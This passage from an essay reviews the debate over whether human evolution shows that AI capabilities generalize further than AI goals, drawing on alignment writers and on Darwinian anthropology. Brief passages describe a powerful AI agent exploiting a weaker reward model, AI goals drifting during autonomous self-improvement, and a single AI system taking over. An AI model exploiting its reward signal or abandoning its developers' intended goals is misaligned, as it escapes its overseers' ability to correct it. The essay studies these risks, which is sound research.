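This is a substantial concession to the shared-failure reading, because on this account some evolved abilities misfire in modern conditions and have to be corrected afterwards. The example also fits the contrast between skills and goals less neatly than it appears to. The student has worked around his adrenaline response without repairing it, so it will surge again at the next test. A woman on a diet does the same with her taste for sugar when she keeps no sweets in the house. Both manage a misfiring evolved response because it obstructs something they want. People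 rarely manage their drives to raise their reproductive fitness, because hardly anyone wants it for its own sake.

In the argument from correction, skills survive change better than goals because people correct themselves according to what they want. They can revise a skill, a habit or even a craving that gets in the way of something they care about more, but they have no reason to revise what they care about most to meet a standard they don't hold. This is hard to deny, and it should apply to any mind that improves itself by its own standards, which is the case that worries alignment writers. But it is nearly true by definition, and it gives no reason to expect goals to fail sooner or more severely than skills when conditions first change.

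A commenter on Ramana Kumar's list of arguments, *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), also sees feedback as the main difficulty. A crude signal for good goals, such as human approval, is easy to find but fails badly once a system optimizes hard for it. This argument too is about correction, and it would be much weaker if someone found a better signal.

### General reasoners and bundles of habits

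Yudkowsky holds that capabilities generalize because a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work, and that no similarly simple core exists for alignment. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though they were never selected for it. A mind made instead of many special-purpose habits, each tied to its own cues, would probably show no asymmetry between capabilities and goals when its environment first changed, because the changed cues would disrupt its habits of judgment as readily as its habits of desire.

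The correction argument does not require a general reasoner. Natural selection works without understanding, by generating variants, keeping those that work and building on them. A community of people with narrow habits could do something similar by copying whichever neighbor had the best harvest. Their farming skills would improve with each generation, even though none of them could reason through a new problem. Their goals would stay the same, since they would still like the same food and company.

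But as Byrnes says, blind trial suits only tasks that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error. Nobody could have reached the Moon by launching crews at random and copying the ones that came back, so people had to judge designs before building them. The Moon landing is therefore evidence that human judgment can reach beyond past trials. It doesn't settle whether this judgment comes from one simple core or from many learned techniques.

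One of Byrnes's commenters suggests that representations built from concepts generalize further than those built from sensations, and that this may be the important division, rather than the one between skills and goals. Human drives mostly respond to sensations, because DNA has little room to specify anything more elaborate. On this account, the taste for sugar fails because it depends on a detector on the tongue, and a goal framed in concepts would hold up better. For example, a diet drink satisfies a craving for sweetness, but a doll doesn't satisfy a couple who want a child. The adrenaline response evolved to aid performance, but it also depends on simple cues and misfires like the taste for sugar. The commenter gives no data, but the suggestion fits these examples at least as well as the idea that goals in general generalize poorly. It also implies that some goals will survive change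 well. Another commenter points out that people still avoid pain and injury, although the main threats are now things like car accidents.

### The case that goals extend further

Millidge begins with a conjecture from a paper on training language models: a reward model, a program that scores answers, usually generalizes better than the model that produces them. He thinks this holds widely because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. If an AI's alignment depends on judging outcomes as people would, alignment should generalize further than capabilities.

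He gives five reasons:

- Developers find reward models easy to build. Often they are a small addition to a much larger model, and language models already judge ethical situations about as well as people do.
- A judge can handle uncertainty by treating anything unfamiliar as bad, while an agent trying to achieve something has to explore.
- Many results in complexity theory indicate that checking a solution, such as a proof, takes far less work than finding one.
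- Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or from being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they like in situations they have never met, long before they can bring those situations about.

People can have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do, so in this sense preferences extend further than capabilities. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague. He has no idea how to make one, but he is firmly against anyone doing so.

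But for the human case, this is the wrong sense of "generalize". A child trying ice cream for the first time immediately finds it delicious, even though it did not exist when human tastes evolved, and fitness plays no part in the judgment. Millidge's argument shows that people easily apply their own standards to new cases, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares claim that those standards no longer match fitness, the standard that shaped them. Both can be true. The ease of extending a want to new things even makes the mismatch worse, because people would not want ice cream if their tastes applied only to familiar foods.

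The comparison with proofs has a similar limit. Checking is easier than finding when the checker has a clear test. To check whether a choice raised their fitness, people would have to count their own and their relatives' descendants over generations and compare the totals with other people's. Nobody can do this at the moment of choosing, and the brain never had access to the answer. The tests people can use, such as tasting a meal, measure a proxy for fitness.

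Experiments on AI systems bear on Millidge's thesis only indirectly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared separately trained reward models with the judgments implicit in a model trained directly to produce preferred answers. In five settings unlike the training data, the implicit judgments dropped in accuracy by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at worst, and they generalized less well than those of the separate models. This supports training a separate model to judge answers, but it doesn't show that the ability to judge answers generalizes further than the ability to produce them, because the study only compared two ways of judging.

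Another difficulty is that a system can know what people value without acting on it. Soares argued that although chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, this gives no reason to think that chimps with enhanced minds would be more willing than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger for the sake of fitness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related early negative result. Researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI behavior. The documents affected its behavior in tests close to the training material, but the two kinds of document led to similar alignment scores in more realistic conversations and tasks. The experiment covers one method and one model, and it doesn't measure whether skills taught the same way would have lasted better.

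Millidge accepts part of this. He doesn't claim to fully understand how an agent, as opposed to a judge, acquires values. He also warns that a powerful agent working directly against a weaker reward model could find situations that the reward model wrongly scores as good. Something similar happened with human taste, as the food industry used modern chemistry to exploit the taste receptors on the tongue.

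### Supervision and autonomy

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by considering how closely people supervise the AI. If they work alongside it at every step, they can say what they want each time a new option appears, and they benefit from how easy options are to judge. If the AI generates, selects and accumulates ideas on its own, its options and ways of thinking change repeatedly without anyone judging them. A motive to obey could still guide such a system in a wide variety of situations, as the optimists expect, but the pessimists doubt that the motive would survive many rounds of change.

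Byrnes leans pessimistic, though without much confidence. He expects developers to build systems that run the whole process alone. Such a system might apply its inventiveness only to the tasks people give it, and not look for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Humans did look for new ways, and turned a taste for exploration into video games. He considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers might also give a system an explicit goal in terms of concepts it has learned. Natural selection never did this for humans, so human evolution doesn't show how well such a goal would hold up.

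If Byrnes's distinction is right, human evolution falls on the unsupervised side, and increasingly so over time, because invention sped up while natural selection did not. The link between human goals and reproductive fitness could then weaken even if human goals are not especially fragile.

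## Which measure of success human behavior should be judged by

Whether human goals have become less tied to reproduction depends partly on what counts as success. Writers who agree on nearly all the facts about modern people still disagree about whether human goals failed, because they use different measures. Some ask whether people consciously pursue fitness, and others count descendants. Still others consider the size of the species, whether evolved drives still operate, or whether humanity lasts in any form.

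### Conscious pursuit of fitness

Soares tests for this with an imaginary offer to kill you and rebuild your atoms into an entity that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A person who cared above all about fitness would think this close to the best offer imaginable, but Soares expects real people to find it abhorrent. He says he would eagerly accept a similar deal if the replacement pursued his own considered values, which suggests that not wanting to die may not be the only reason people would refuse the original offer. But he would accept partly because he would expect the replacement to bring him back before long.

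*A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a gentler version. It describes a hypothetical future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that many parents would be thrilled, and that the treatment would eventually become universal if it proved safe and cheap. If they are right, people want children and families but don't care whether the children carry DNA.

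Jacob Cannell thinks a few people do pursue something like fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he cites the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with a pseudonymous critic, he adds men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for trivial pay. The critic accepts the most prolific donors, and probably Genghis Khan, as examples, but rejects Cannell's example of Elon Musk because Musk could have far more children by donating sperm.

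Nearly everyone fails this test, but so did their ancestors, who had no concept of fitness to pursue. Since people never had fitness as a goal, that goal can't have failed to carry over to modern conditions. The result supports the weaker claim that selection doesn't make its own criterion a goal of the minds it produces, but it favors neither the asymmetry reading nor the shared-failure reading.

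It is also weak evidence of whether behavior serves fitness. The biologist Richard Alexander thought people could serve their reproductive success while vehemently denying that they sought it. Alexander (1990) describes a chain in which status may correlate with power, power with wealth, and wealth with access to the resources needed for reproduction. In the constructed model used earlier, such correlations multiply if each link affects reproduction only through the next. Four links of 0.9 each, the last running from resources to reproduction, give a coupling of 0.66 between status and fitness. If the last link falls to 0.3, the coupling drops to 0.22, even though status still brings power, wealth and resources as reliably as before.

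### Individual reproductive success

Modern people seem to do badly if success is measured by number of descendants. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* observes that people compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate sperm or eggs, and that sperm and egg banks have to pay donors. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to father thousands of children. A commenter on Sotala's essay notes that some serial sperm donors have hundreds of offspring, and calculates that a typical reader is passing up a fitness gain of more than 10,000 percent.

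Sotala replies that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favored donating to them. That explains why people don't donate, but they still have fewer descendants than they could.

Cannell objects to measuring success by whether individuals reproduce. In many species only a tiny fraction do, so individual failure is normal and even necessary for selection to work. His critic answers that one should ask whether an individual would have had more offspring by trying. A stag that loses every fight tried to mate, whereas a couple using contraception deliberately avoided pregnancy. Cannell says the reason an individual fails to reproduce makes no difference to selection. That is true, but the reason matters a great deal in determining whether the couple's goals or their abilities are responsible.

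Any score for reproductive success also needs a baseline. If the baseline is other people, the species as a whole can't fail, because fitness is relative. If the baseline is the most children a person could have, almost everyone has always failed. Many of the tyrants in the example lived long before modern contraception and still had far fewer children than their power allowed, which is better evidence that people never maximized reproduction than that they recently stopped. Evidence that goals failed to generalize would have to show that the gap between what people could do for their fitness and what they actually do has widened since ancestral times.

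### The dispute over Darwinian anthropology

Anthropologists had a similar argument decades earlier. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, researchers in what became known as Darwinian anthropology studied how customs affected the number of children people had. Napoleon Chagnon found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who hadn't. Crook and Crook collected reproductive data on Tibetans and concluded that marriages of one woman to several men raised fitness in certain conditions. In their view, the central Darwinian prediction was that people try, consciously or not, to optimize their reproductive success.

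The anthropologist Donald Symons thought such studies revealed almost nothing about the human mind. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) distinguishes a trait's present effect on reproduction from the function for which selection shaped it. For example, if fever evolved to fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest offspring, because they are the sickest. He also doubts that Chagnon would have changed his view of human psychology if killers had turned out to have no more children than other men.

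To show how the approaches differ, Symons uses Robert Bailey's study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked home, to get enough to smoke for 12 hours. The habit damaged their health and kept men from earning the wealth that helped them obtain wives. Someone who expects behavior to raise fitness has to look for a hidden benefit. Symons sees no need for one, and thinks the drugs' effects on the brain help to show how selection shaped it.

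Paul Turke, whose 1990 article Symons was answering, defended the older studies as a way to learn about evolved mechanisms. As Symons reports it, Turke held that consciousness lets people imagine social scenarios, and that it evolved because culture kept producing new situations. If so, measuring reproduction would show how close this general ability comes to maximizing fitness. Symons objects that any kind of mind could produce behavior that happens to raise fitness, so the measurements don't narrow down what the mechanism is. He also denies that behavior is surprisingly adaptive. People in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and they know this because they can see that some couples much like themselves have very large families.

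In the same journal, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that present selection can shape only future organisms. Apart from luck, an organism behaves adaptively today only because present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to its evolved design. They applied this to planning too, since people understand a new situation by sorting it into categories that ancestral conditions shaped.

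This principle applies equally to skills and drives, so it is close to the shared-failure reading. Turke's view doesn't fit either reading very well. If consciousness evolved to keep behavior adaptive in new social conditions, both human skills and the pursuit of fitness should have carried over to some extent.

But Tooby and Cosmides's principle isn't enough to determine how much any skill or drive has suffered. Symons points out that an environment counts as new for a species if even one feature that matters has moved outside its old range, while much else may be unchanged. Gravity is the same, and so, presumably, are the conditions for seeing objects in depth. People step out of the way of trucks, although no ancestor ever saw one, because a truck is still a large object moving toward them. The supply of sugar, however, has changed enormously. Comparing good depth perception with a harmful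 taste for sugar therefore means comparing a skill whose conditions barely changed with a drive whose conditions changed a great deal.

### Growth of the species

Cannell measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and so by population. He says humans outnumber a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000, so brains that pursued proxies for fitness still increased fitness enormously. He compares Soares to an engineer who criticizes one detail of a design and ignores its near-record score. If intelligence tended to stop species from reproducing, Cannell would expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out this way. The lack of ruins is weak evidence for his view because, as far as anyone knows, no other species on Earth ever became that intelligent.

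Symons reports an earlier, more cautious version of the argument from John Tooby, which is that people can't have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of agriculture, because the population has grown so much since then.

Cannell's critics reply that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that carriers of a gene always have 10 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene also harms the whole group, cutting everyone's reproduction by a fifth once all of them carry it. Because carriers keep their advantage, the gene spreads to everyone. By then each individual leaves 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88 descendants for every one needed to keep numbers steady, so the population shrinks by 12 percent per generation.

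Cannell answers that groups and species compete too, which protects them against such genes. The critic in the dialogue accepts that this happens but thinks selection between genes within a species accounts for most of human design. In the comments under Cannell's essay, the critic also objects to choosing the goal after seeing the result. If an observer can look at the extreme outcome of a long search and then call it the goal, no search can fail.

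Humans pass Cannell's test, but population reflects skill at least as much as goals. Farming and medicine would have raised it even if people's drives had become much worse guides to fitness. A commenter on Cannell's essay ranks species by total body mass and finds that only cattle outrank humans, because humans breed them for food. Their rank doesn't show that their drives suit modern conditions especially well. Human population growth is also a problem for a crude shared-failure reading, since people could hardly have multiplied if their skills and drives had both collapsed. Anyone defending that reading has to argue that people corrected their skills quickly enough to outweigh the damage.

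Cannell also argues that a population can serve fitness well even if nearly every individual serves it badly, because individual deviations average out. But averaging only cancels deviations that differ from person to person, not a change that moves almost everyone the same way, as cheap contraception may. He grants that the comparison with AI is much less reassuring if a single system takes over the world, since there would be no population to average over.

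### Drives that still operate

Sotala denies that selection ever aimed at fitness. He imagines a breeder who wants light-colored moths. From a population of 100, the breeder breeds all the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half the dark ones. This raises the share of the light gene from 60 percent to 67.5 percent, so the light gene has higher fitness than the dark one. But the breeder was selecting for color, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly he favored light moths. In nature the favored trait keeps changing. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths were better hidden from birds and became common, and when the air cleared, light moths took over again.

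On this view, the test is whether people still have the particular drives that selection favored. People still like food and sex, and most still want children. Sotala adds that the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a child needs years of care to survive. Foragers limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception. People have always weighed children against other things they wanted, and farmers, for whom children were an economic asset, had more of them than foragers did. People in rich societies with small families may just be weighing the same drives in new circumstances.

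Sotala thinks the human case is weak evidence that AI alignment can work. Selection favored caring about offspring, and people still care about their children. Developers could also train an AI toward one steady target, which selection never gave humans.

One of his commenters replies that drives can persist even as behavior changes wildly. An abstract drive such as curiosity doesn't prescribe any particular action, so it once led people to test which plants were edible and now leads them to build rockets. Sotala responds that an ancient listener could still understand why people would want to visit the Moon or wipe out a disease. Another commenter asks how Sotala's view could make a false prediction, since people also still have the two eyes that selection gave them.

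That worry is serious. Human genes have probably changed little in the relevant period, so we would expect most drives to keep operating no matter how badly they now serve fitness.

Evolved skills pass the same easy test. An untrained pilot's sense of pursuit still operates in orbit, and it still leads him to speed up. A stricter test would be whether each drive or skill still achieves what selection favored it for, such as nourishment for the taste for sugar. Some drives and some skills would fail that test, as the shared-failure reading implies.

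### Persistence in any form

In 2024, Katja Grace used the broadest measure. In her widest sense, natural selection favors whatever tends to exist, including ideas that stay in people's minds and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Genes are one especially productive case. She thinks humanity is doing astonishingly well by this standard because it may yet spread to other galaxies, even though people aren't trying as hard as they could and may still destroy themselves.

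Her critics reply that survival and expansion help with almost any aim. If people settle other galaxies, they may do it for glory or curiosity, and their success would be evidence of their capabilities but not of a goal inherited from selection. The measure is also too easy to pass. A rock passes it without goals or skills, so a good score can't show whether either carried over.

### The designer who comes back

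In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes replaces natural selection with a fictional designer called Ev, who wants each human to have high fitness. 100,000 years ago, she gives people a learning brain and drives such as an aversion to pain. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave well by her standard, then leaves them alone until 2025.

When she returns, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of a tattoo, and others who satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. She expected that nobody would explicitly want fitness, because nobody in her tests did, but she is surprised by how much more this matters once people can reshape their surroundings.

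Byrnes then asks how Ev would feel if people replaced their DNA with a different molecule. She might be pleased if she had wanted them to spread any hereditary material, or horrified if she had wanted them to spread DNA in particular. She would have built the same ancient humans with either aim, so we can't tell from those humans which one she had. Byrnes says readers can make up their own answer.

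Real selection has no hidden aim. Symons had already written that fitness maximizing is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer." Tooby and Cosmides argue that because selection resembles goal-seeking, people mistakenly assume that the organisms it produces must be striving for fitness. Cannell and Grace therefore can't show that selection's aim was large populations or lasting existence, nor can their opponents show that it was copies of DNA.

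Cannell's critic came to accept this during the dialogue and restated the argument without giving selection a goal. In this version, a process selects strongly for one thing but produces an agent that pursues another, and the two matched only while conditions stayed the same. The critic calls such an agent "selection-misaligned" and calls an agent "values-misaligned" if it tramples the goals of the agent that made it. Humans can only be selection-misaligned with respect to selection, but an AI system could be misaligned with its developers in both senses, because developers have goals.

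Ev's surprise is a poor measure of whether goals in particular failed, because vaccines and rockets would astonish her as much as video games would, and nobody counts vaccines or rockets as failures of human skill.

### One standard for skills and goals

The table applies each measure to human goals and then to human skills.

| Measure | Human goals | Human skills |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious pursuit of fitness | Fail, as they did in ancestral times | Hardly anyone uses their skills for this purpose |
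| Individual reproductive success | Far below what is possible, with no agreed ancestral baseline | Mixed, since medicine saves children and contraception prevents births |
| Growth of the species | Pass, though skills may deserve the credit | Pass |
| Evolved mechanisms still operate | Mostly pass | Mostly pass |
| Persistence in any form | Pass so far | Pass so far |

None of these measures, when applied to both skills and goals, shows skills clearly succeeding where goals fail. The asymmetry reading has that contrast because skills are judged by what people want and goals by what selection favored. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend using two standards, since any goal would pass if judged only by itself, so goals need an outside standard. An AI developer would likewise want to know both how capable a system is and whether it pursues what the developer intended.

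Their opponents also mix standards. Cannell credits human goals for the size of the human population, which human skills made possible. Sotala counts a drive as successful if it still operates, but anyone who says that evolved skills misfire holds skills to a stricter standard.

Goals and skills can be compared fairly on different measures if both are measured as changes from the ancestral level. For goals, the relevant change is in coupling, and for skills, it is in how well people judge the way to get what they pursue. People have fewer children than they could, but this matters little here because it was probably true of their ancestors too. Human evolution shows that capabilities generalize further than goals only if coupling has fallen, and has fallen further than skill did when both faced changes of similar size.

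## Whether the human case shows generalization at all

Measuring how well human goals and skills have generalized since ancestral times makes sense only if they were shaped in one environment and now operate in another. The retraining reading denies this for most skills and values. In Pope's version, people inherit mainly a learning process and a set of reward circuits. He also argues that selection could not make fitness a goal for early humans, because they had no concept of it.

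### Different training runs

Pope compares brains with neural networks at three levels. The genome determines which regions a brain has, what triggers reward and how experience changes the connections between neurons, much as training code does for a network. The connections store what the person has learned, as a network's weights do. The neurons' momentary activity applies this knowledge to the current situation. Selection acts on the genome and has little direct effect on the connections, because children don't inherit them.

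A test of generalization runs the same trained system in new conditions. Pope says that in human history, one copy of the system learned in the old environment, while a fresh copy learned in the new one, and the two behave differently. Identical twins raised in Lisbon and Osaka will also speak different languages, but nobody would call that a failure to generalize.

Pope applies this to ice cream in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Selection favored circuits that make sugar, fat and salt rewarding, and a modern child with those circuits learns to seek out ice cream. On this account, people's desire for ice cream is not a misapplied form of a desire for gazelle meat that they learned earlier.

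In 2022, Pope made the same point in terms of prediction:

P(values | learning process, reward circuits, environment, history of selection) = P(values | learning process, reward circuits, environment)

Pope argued that someone who already knew how a person learns, what rewards them and what they have lived through could not predict their values any better by studying the history of selection. He concluded that the way people acquire values within a lifetime is much better evidence about how training shapes goals, because there are billions of people to study, while the human species evolved only once, in conditions that are hard to reconstruct. In roughly estimating what AI training will produce, he gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight, human evolution about 4 percent, and the rest to other evidence such as economics and machine learning. He said he hadn't thought deeply about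 these figures, and he later moved much of the weight to machine learning.

The equation is plausible if "environment" covers everything that happens to a person. Someone who knew all three terms on the right-hand side would learn nothing more about the left-hand side from the history of selection. But selection is still relevant, because it produced two of those terms.

### How much faster brains learn than genes change

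Pope also uses the comparison between selection and lifetime learning to explain why human abilities grew so quickly. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives roughly 1.2 billion updates per brain per generation. By his count, selection makes one update in that time, when some people leave more descendants than others.

He argues that in most animals, death wipes out almost everything the brain has learned, while humans pass some of it on. His rough figure of 100,000 comes from assuming that culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, which reduces 1.2 billion updates to about 120,000.

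Only the length of a generation is close to a measured value. Pope assumes the two updates per second, which he considers conservative, and he picks one part in 10,000 to show that even a small fraction would be enough. He also assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one update by selection. This is the least secure assumption, because selection acts on many genes across a whole population at once, while many of a brain's updates record things like where the keys are. On the other hand, he counts the updates in only one brain, and culture can draw on those in everyone's. The table shows how the result changes with two of these inputs. The alternatives to Pope's figures are invented.

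| Share of learning that culture keeps | Worth of a brain update, compared with one by selection | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Equal | about 126,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Equal | about 1,260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One thousandth | about 126 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One thousandth | about 1.3 |

The last row can't be right, because the historical record shows that people have transformed their tools many times over in a few hundred generations. That record is also much better evidence than the calculation for the claim that culture changes faster than genes.

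If Pope is right, human skills reached new fields because each generation gave its children more to learn from. His explanation probably understates what individuals add, since in Byrnes's example, mathematicians in a locked building make progress without any new data.

### Whether an understood cause can still be evidence

Pope concludes from this that if people understand why human abilities took off, and that cause is absent from AI development, they have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI. He compares the situation to a car company whose vehicles sometimes exploded because its managers had used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers could learn almost nothing from this about whether their own cars would explode.

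Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent, since the causes of past events never match the present case exactly. He would learn something even from the landmines about how far to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers. He also asks readers to suppose that civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with slow, steady gains in ability, and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Anyone who learned this would surely worry less about AI, he argues, so the actual history must be at least somewhat worrying.

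Pope answered in terms of probability. The rule for updating on evidence is:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, if there is a general cause) / P(observation, if there isn't)

Human abilities suddenly took off while human goals diverged from fitness. This may have a general cause, some feature of optimizing processes that tends to produce the same result in AI. As Pope reads Soares, what happened to humans was almost certain if such a cause exists and very unlikely otherwise, which makes it strong evidence for the cause. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because learning is so much faster than selection that abilities were bound to take off once culture could accumulate. In his view, it is therefore almost no evidence for a general cause. He considers the slow history that Mowshowitz imagines nearly impossible.

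How much the observation counts as evidence for a general cause depends on Pope's confidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone initially gives a general cause a 50 percent chance and thinks it would make the observation certain. If the observation had a 95 percent chance of happening without a general cause, seeing it raises the probability of the cause only to 51 percent. If it had a 50 percent chance, the probability rises to 67 percent, and if it had a 5 percent chance, to 95 percent. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence, and Pope could still be right that it is too little to matter. The remaining question is how well anyone understands why human abilities took off.

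The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks people who argue from human evolution understand it poorly, and rates Pope's account as somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass information to their offspring without using genes, for example by letting them imitate their parents or by leaving them a dam to live in. About 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes this as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. He finds it suspicious that, if animals could already pass on what they learned, such a large advantage would have gone unused before humans.

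He suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when the average idea or technique began to spread to more than one new person. People could then find useful things such as fire, language and trade through cultural evolution. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world where anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. People there might have plenty of capacity to pass the string on but not yet know it.

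The great learning capacity of modern children also doesn't show what started the process. Kulveit points out that humans evolved genetically for roughly ten thousand generations in conditions that culture had already changed, so the capacity may be a result of culture. Similarly, chihuahuas are more loyal than wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors were first domesticated because they were unusually loyal.

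One reply to Kulveit is that these other channels carry far less information than speech. Imitation shows a young animal what to do but not why it works, and no beaver improves on its parents' design. This answers his list of channels well, but it doesn't establish what changed first in humans. Kulveit's criticism therefore makes it harder to claim that the human takeoff was inevitable even without a general cause. It doesn't show that there was such a cause, and he is skeptical of strong conclusions from human evolution. His criticism also leaves the retraining reading mostly intact, since children have to learn afresh regardless of whether culture began with fire, speech or something else.

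### A goal that nobody could have had

Selection can strengthen a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others. Pope argued in 2022 that selection therefore could not have given early humans a desire for fitness, because nobody had the concept and so nobody could value fitness more than anyone else did. Learning could not have produced the desire either, because reward strengthens the thoughts that lead up to it, and nobody was thinking about fitness. Genes could in principle build the concept in, but they would have to specify a whole model of heredity.

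Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, raised the same point in a December 2025 talk, calling it a notable difference between natural selection and AI training. The creatures that selection shaped did not necessarily have a concept of fitness that could become a motive, whereas AI systems trained on human writing plausibly have concepts of what people want from them. In his view, having the right concept helps, but such systems could well end up with strange motives anyway.

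Soares could reply that even if people never had fitness as a goal, they now have the concept and still don't adopt it as one. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell's critic adds that people often knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes.

But Pope's account predicts this too. Selection shaped our reward circuits, which respond to things like sugar and company, long before anyone came up with inclusive fitness in the twentieth century. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if circuits that made our ancestors value food and children also made their descendants value fitness as soon as someone explained it. A student who hears about fitness in a biology class gets little or no reward for thinking about it. Soares's observation therefore can't show what would happen to a mind that understood the criterion throughout training and was rewarded for pursuing it.

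The argument from the missing concept is weaker for goals close to fitness. Alexander (1979) stresses that people have complex and accurate knowledge of the differences among their kin, and takes this as support for the idea that helping relatives has been a major way of reproducing. People who can keep track of nephews and second cousins can also count grandchildren. Cannell observes in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that "be fruitful and multiply" is hardly a new concept.

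Selection did not give people an overriding desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible. One commenter in the debate says that picturing a couple of grandchildren feels nicer than picturing none, but that a hundred feels worse, and that a wish to read books has far more influence on their daily life. The commenter concludes that the lack of a concept can't be what stopped selection from producing people who aim at something close to fitness. Other possible obstacles include early humans' limited ability to plan decades ahead and the difficulty of linking a gene to an idea that each brain has to learn for itself.

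Timing may be another obstacle, because grandchildren arrive decades after the choices that led to them, too late for reward to reinforce those choices. A meal or a baby's smile gives feedback at once, so selection could more easily favor drives tied to events like these. In a stable environment, such drives would have worked nearly as well. This explains why humans have proxy drives, but not how well those drives worked when the environment changed.

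### What people did inherit

The main objection to the retraining reading is that not everything starts afresh. A commenter on Sotala's essay agrees that people still have roughly the drives selection gave them, but has never heard a version of the argument from evolution that depends on a new drive having appeared. A commenter on Pope's essay says that, with one exception, Pope's explanation of ice cream is basically the one Yudkowsky would give. The child's new habit of asking for ice cream is rewarded by a circuit built from an old, inherited plan.

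Pope himself accepts that the genome supplies more than a blank learner. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that it specifies how the brain's cortex is structured at birth, though with little information about behavior, and that it also specifies some circuits exactly. Elsewhere he gives the control of the heartbeat as an example, and probably the reflex that pulls a hand back from a hot stove. Both skills and goals can therefore be either inherited or learned:

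| | Inherited | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Pulling a hand back from heat | Calculating an orbit |
| Goal | Liking sweet tastes | Wanting one football team to win |

The usual example compares rocketry, a learned skill, with the taste for ice cream, an inherited goal. It would be fairer to compare that taste with an inherited skill, such as a reflex, and inherited skills can fail too. A cook who jerks his hand back from a hot pan handle may spill boiling oil on himself. Learned goals also fit modern conditions as easily as learned skills do. Modern football fans, for example, readily want their team to win, although none of their ancestors supported one.

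### What survives of the two main readings

If the retraining reading is right about most skills and values, supporters of the asymmetry reading can't use the Moon landing as an example of trained skills carrying over. They can still make the narrower claim that the ability to learn carried over, while the inherited reward circuits no longer track fitness as they did.

But the learning process is also more flexible than the circuits. It adjusts to whatever it meets, while a taste circuit gives much the same response to the same cue. The contrast may therefore be between flexible and fixed parts of the mind, not between capabilities and goals as such. The best defense of the asymmetry reading is that the two contrasts go together. A learner can tell success from failure only by some standard, and if that standard changed as freely as the learner's skills, nothing would steer its learning.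 So in any mind that learns from reward, whatever defines reward probably has to be more rigid than the skills it trains. This would be a general reason for goals to lag behind, but it doesn't establish how fast the world has to change before the lag does damage.

The shared-failure reading still holds for any skills the genome specifies, since modern life hasn't retrained them any more than it has our liking for sugar. There may be few such skills if Pope is right that the cortex starts with little information about behavior, which would fit the evidence that people in unfamiliar country depend heavily on what others have taught them. The untrained pilot who speeds up to catch a craft ahead could have learned that habit as a child chasing friends. His mistake would still be a failure to generalize, but from his own childhood rather than from ancestral conditions.

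That makes individual lives the better place to look for generalization, because the same mind moves from one environment to another. Pope imagines someone finding a button that would give them the greatest possible reward by stimulating their brain directly, but would also kill a member of their family. He expects most people would refuse to press it. They learned to love their family partly because family life was rewarding, and they keep loving them even when a much larger reward is available elsewhere. He also thinks a person who likes dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining great power, though he says this depends on the person.

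People who refuse the button are failing by the standard of the reward that trained them, and Pope accepts that humans are misaligned with their own reward circuits in this sense. But the refusers' goals have held up perfectly if judged by what they love. A defender of the asymmetry reading could rebuild the argument from this case, since these people understand an unfamiliar device well enough to use it but don't pursue the reward that shaped them. However, nobody has run the experiment, and the fact that some people take up addictive drugs suggests that people's choices would vary.

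Mowshowitz finds this only slightly reassuring about AI. He argues that if people's values depend so heavily on the conditions they grew up in, an AI system's goals should depend just as heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. Pope replies that a system's goals could hardly come from anything other than its training.

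## Birth records and genetic data on modern reproduction

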